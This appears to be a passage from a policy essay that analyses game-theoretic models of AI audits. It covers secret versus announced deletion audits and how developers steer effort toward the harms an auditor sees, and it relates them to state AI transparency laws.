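A company has to delete some people's data. Thorough deletion makes its model less accurate, so the company chooses how much of the data's influence to leave in the model, measured by ε (epsilon), where zero means none. The auditor runs m tests, each at a cost, and catches the company with probability 1 − e^(−mε), so more tests or less thorough deletion make detection more likely. A company that fails any test pays a fine and has to redo the deletion to a minimum standard. The auditor wants to collect more in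 fines than it spends on tests and to keep ε low.

If the number of tests is secret, the company must guess it, and in equilibrium it guesses correctly. If the auditor announces the number first, the company adjusts to it. Suppose the fine is 20, a test costs 1 and the company has to delete 2% of its training data. With most other settings taken from the simulations by Lin and colleagues, their equations give:

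| Auditor's policy | Tests | Influence left behind (ε) | Chance of getting caught | Fines minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 6.2 | 0.084 | 40% | 1.9 |
| Announced, auditor cares mostly about money | 2.7 | 0.118 | 27% | 2.8 |
| Announced, auditor cares a lot about deletion | 9.6 | 0.071 | 49% | 0.3 |

The "secret" row of the table is the same whatever the auditor cares about, because the company can't see how many tests the auditor has chosen. Running extra tests wouldn't make the company delete more, so the auditor considers only fines and costs. Announcing the number of tests lets the auditor influence the company. The auditor can use that influence to demand better deletion or to save money by testing less.

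Lin and colleagues prove that announcing always makes the auditor better off by its own standards, but the people who wanted their data deleted may be worse off, as in the second row. In this example, announcing improves deletion only if the auditor values a fall of 0.01 in ε at more than about three-quarters of the cost of a test. Lin and colleagues recommend that regulators reconsider secret audits, but whether this is good advice depends on what the regulator wants.

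Oddly, the auditor in the model gains from fines, so it profits when companies misbehave. The tests also penalise any imperfect deletion, so in the secret case the company is caught 40% of the time even though it beats the minimum standard of 0.1. Lin and colleagues tried their accuracy formula on a small program that recognises handwritten digits, which is much simpler than a frontier model. The company in their model publishes nothing, so the model can't show whether announcing audits would lead to fuller system cards.

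Illinois audits are announced in this sense, since developers know that one will come each year. But the developer pays the auditor a fee, and the auditor collects no fines. If the fee is fixed, the auditor saves money by checking less thoroughly, and only its professional standards, its reputation and the state's scrutiny give it reason not to.

### Effort goes where the auditor can see

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes how privacy protections can leave an auditor with a clearer view of some problems than others. The auditor receives statistics about several kinds of harm, such as how often a screening system wrongly flags members of each group. A trusted service adds random noise to each statistic to protect the people in the data. The total privacy loss is limited, so making one statistic more precise makes another less precise.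 The auditor must also divide its limited capacity for following up on the results.

The developer knows both decisions before it chooses where to focus its efforts to reduce harm. It wants to use as little effort as possible to reduce the harm the auditor will notice, so it works hardest on the harms the auditor sees best and neglects the others.

Burnat and Davidson give an example with three kinds of harm. Each starts at 1, and the first matters three times as much as either of the others.

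| | Auditor treats all three equally | Auditor concentrates on the first |
|---|---|---|
| First harm after the developer's efforts | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Each of the other two | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |

Concentrating on the most important harm reduces the weighted total by about 5%, but the two less visible harms get worse and the unweighted total rises by about 3%. Whether the policy helps depends on whether the auditor has ranked the harms correctly.

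Burnat and Davidson's proof that strategic developers make matters worse covers only two otherwise identical harms. It assumes that the developer spends its whole budget and that the less visible harm counts for at least as much in their measure, which weights harm by how poorly the audit observes it. They also offer a method for planning audits that anticipates the developer's response. In their simulations with unequal importance weights, it did 13% to 20% better on the same measure than simply following those weights. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether real developers respond as in the model, and that they know of no evidence that AI audits already use such privacy protection. A real developer might also tamper with the figures, which the model doesn't allow.

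The incentive could still arise without added noise. The state laws focus on catastrophic risks, so a developer with a limited safety budget may spend more on weapons-related tests and less on testing whether its model misleads ordinary users. That might be the right priority, but an audit under the Illinois act wouldn't show what the developer had neglected as a result.

### Less testing and narrower promises

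Matthews and Postlewaite's worry, that sellers who must publish their test results will stop testing, applies only partly here. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and must follow that framework, so not testing at all would be hard to defend. But its transparency report need only include summaries of assessments made under the framework. A developer that fears a bad result could test informally outside the framework, or write the framework so that it doesn't include that test. It would then have no specific duty to publish the result, though a reassuring statement that omitted it might still be misleading.

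The risk of narrower promises seems greater to me than the risk of no testing.

 

SB 53 makes a developer liable for failing to follow its own framework, so specific commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones. OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute already depended on the wording of a single requirement. Anthropic's document for California is thinner, as one would expect from a company that wants to limit its liability. A developer can also lawfully withdraw a commitment if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so readers may rely on a promise for up to a month after the developer has dropped it.

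There are better reasons to keep part of an audit private. A full account of how a model helped with a weapons test could be dangerous, and an auditor who has read it can vouch for a published summary without releasing the details. That would help readers, who usually can't verify the results themselves. But the grounds for redaction include public safety and cybersecurity, so a developer may often lawfully redact the results it would most like to hide. Readers would then depend on an auditor the developer chose, and the first of these audits isn't due until 2028.
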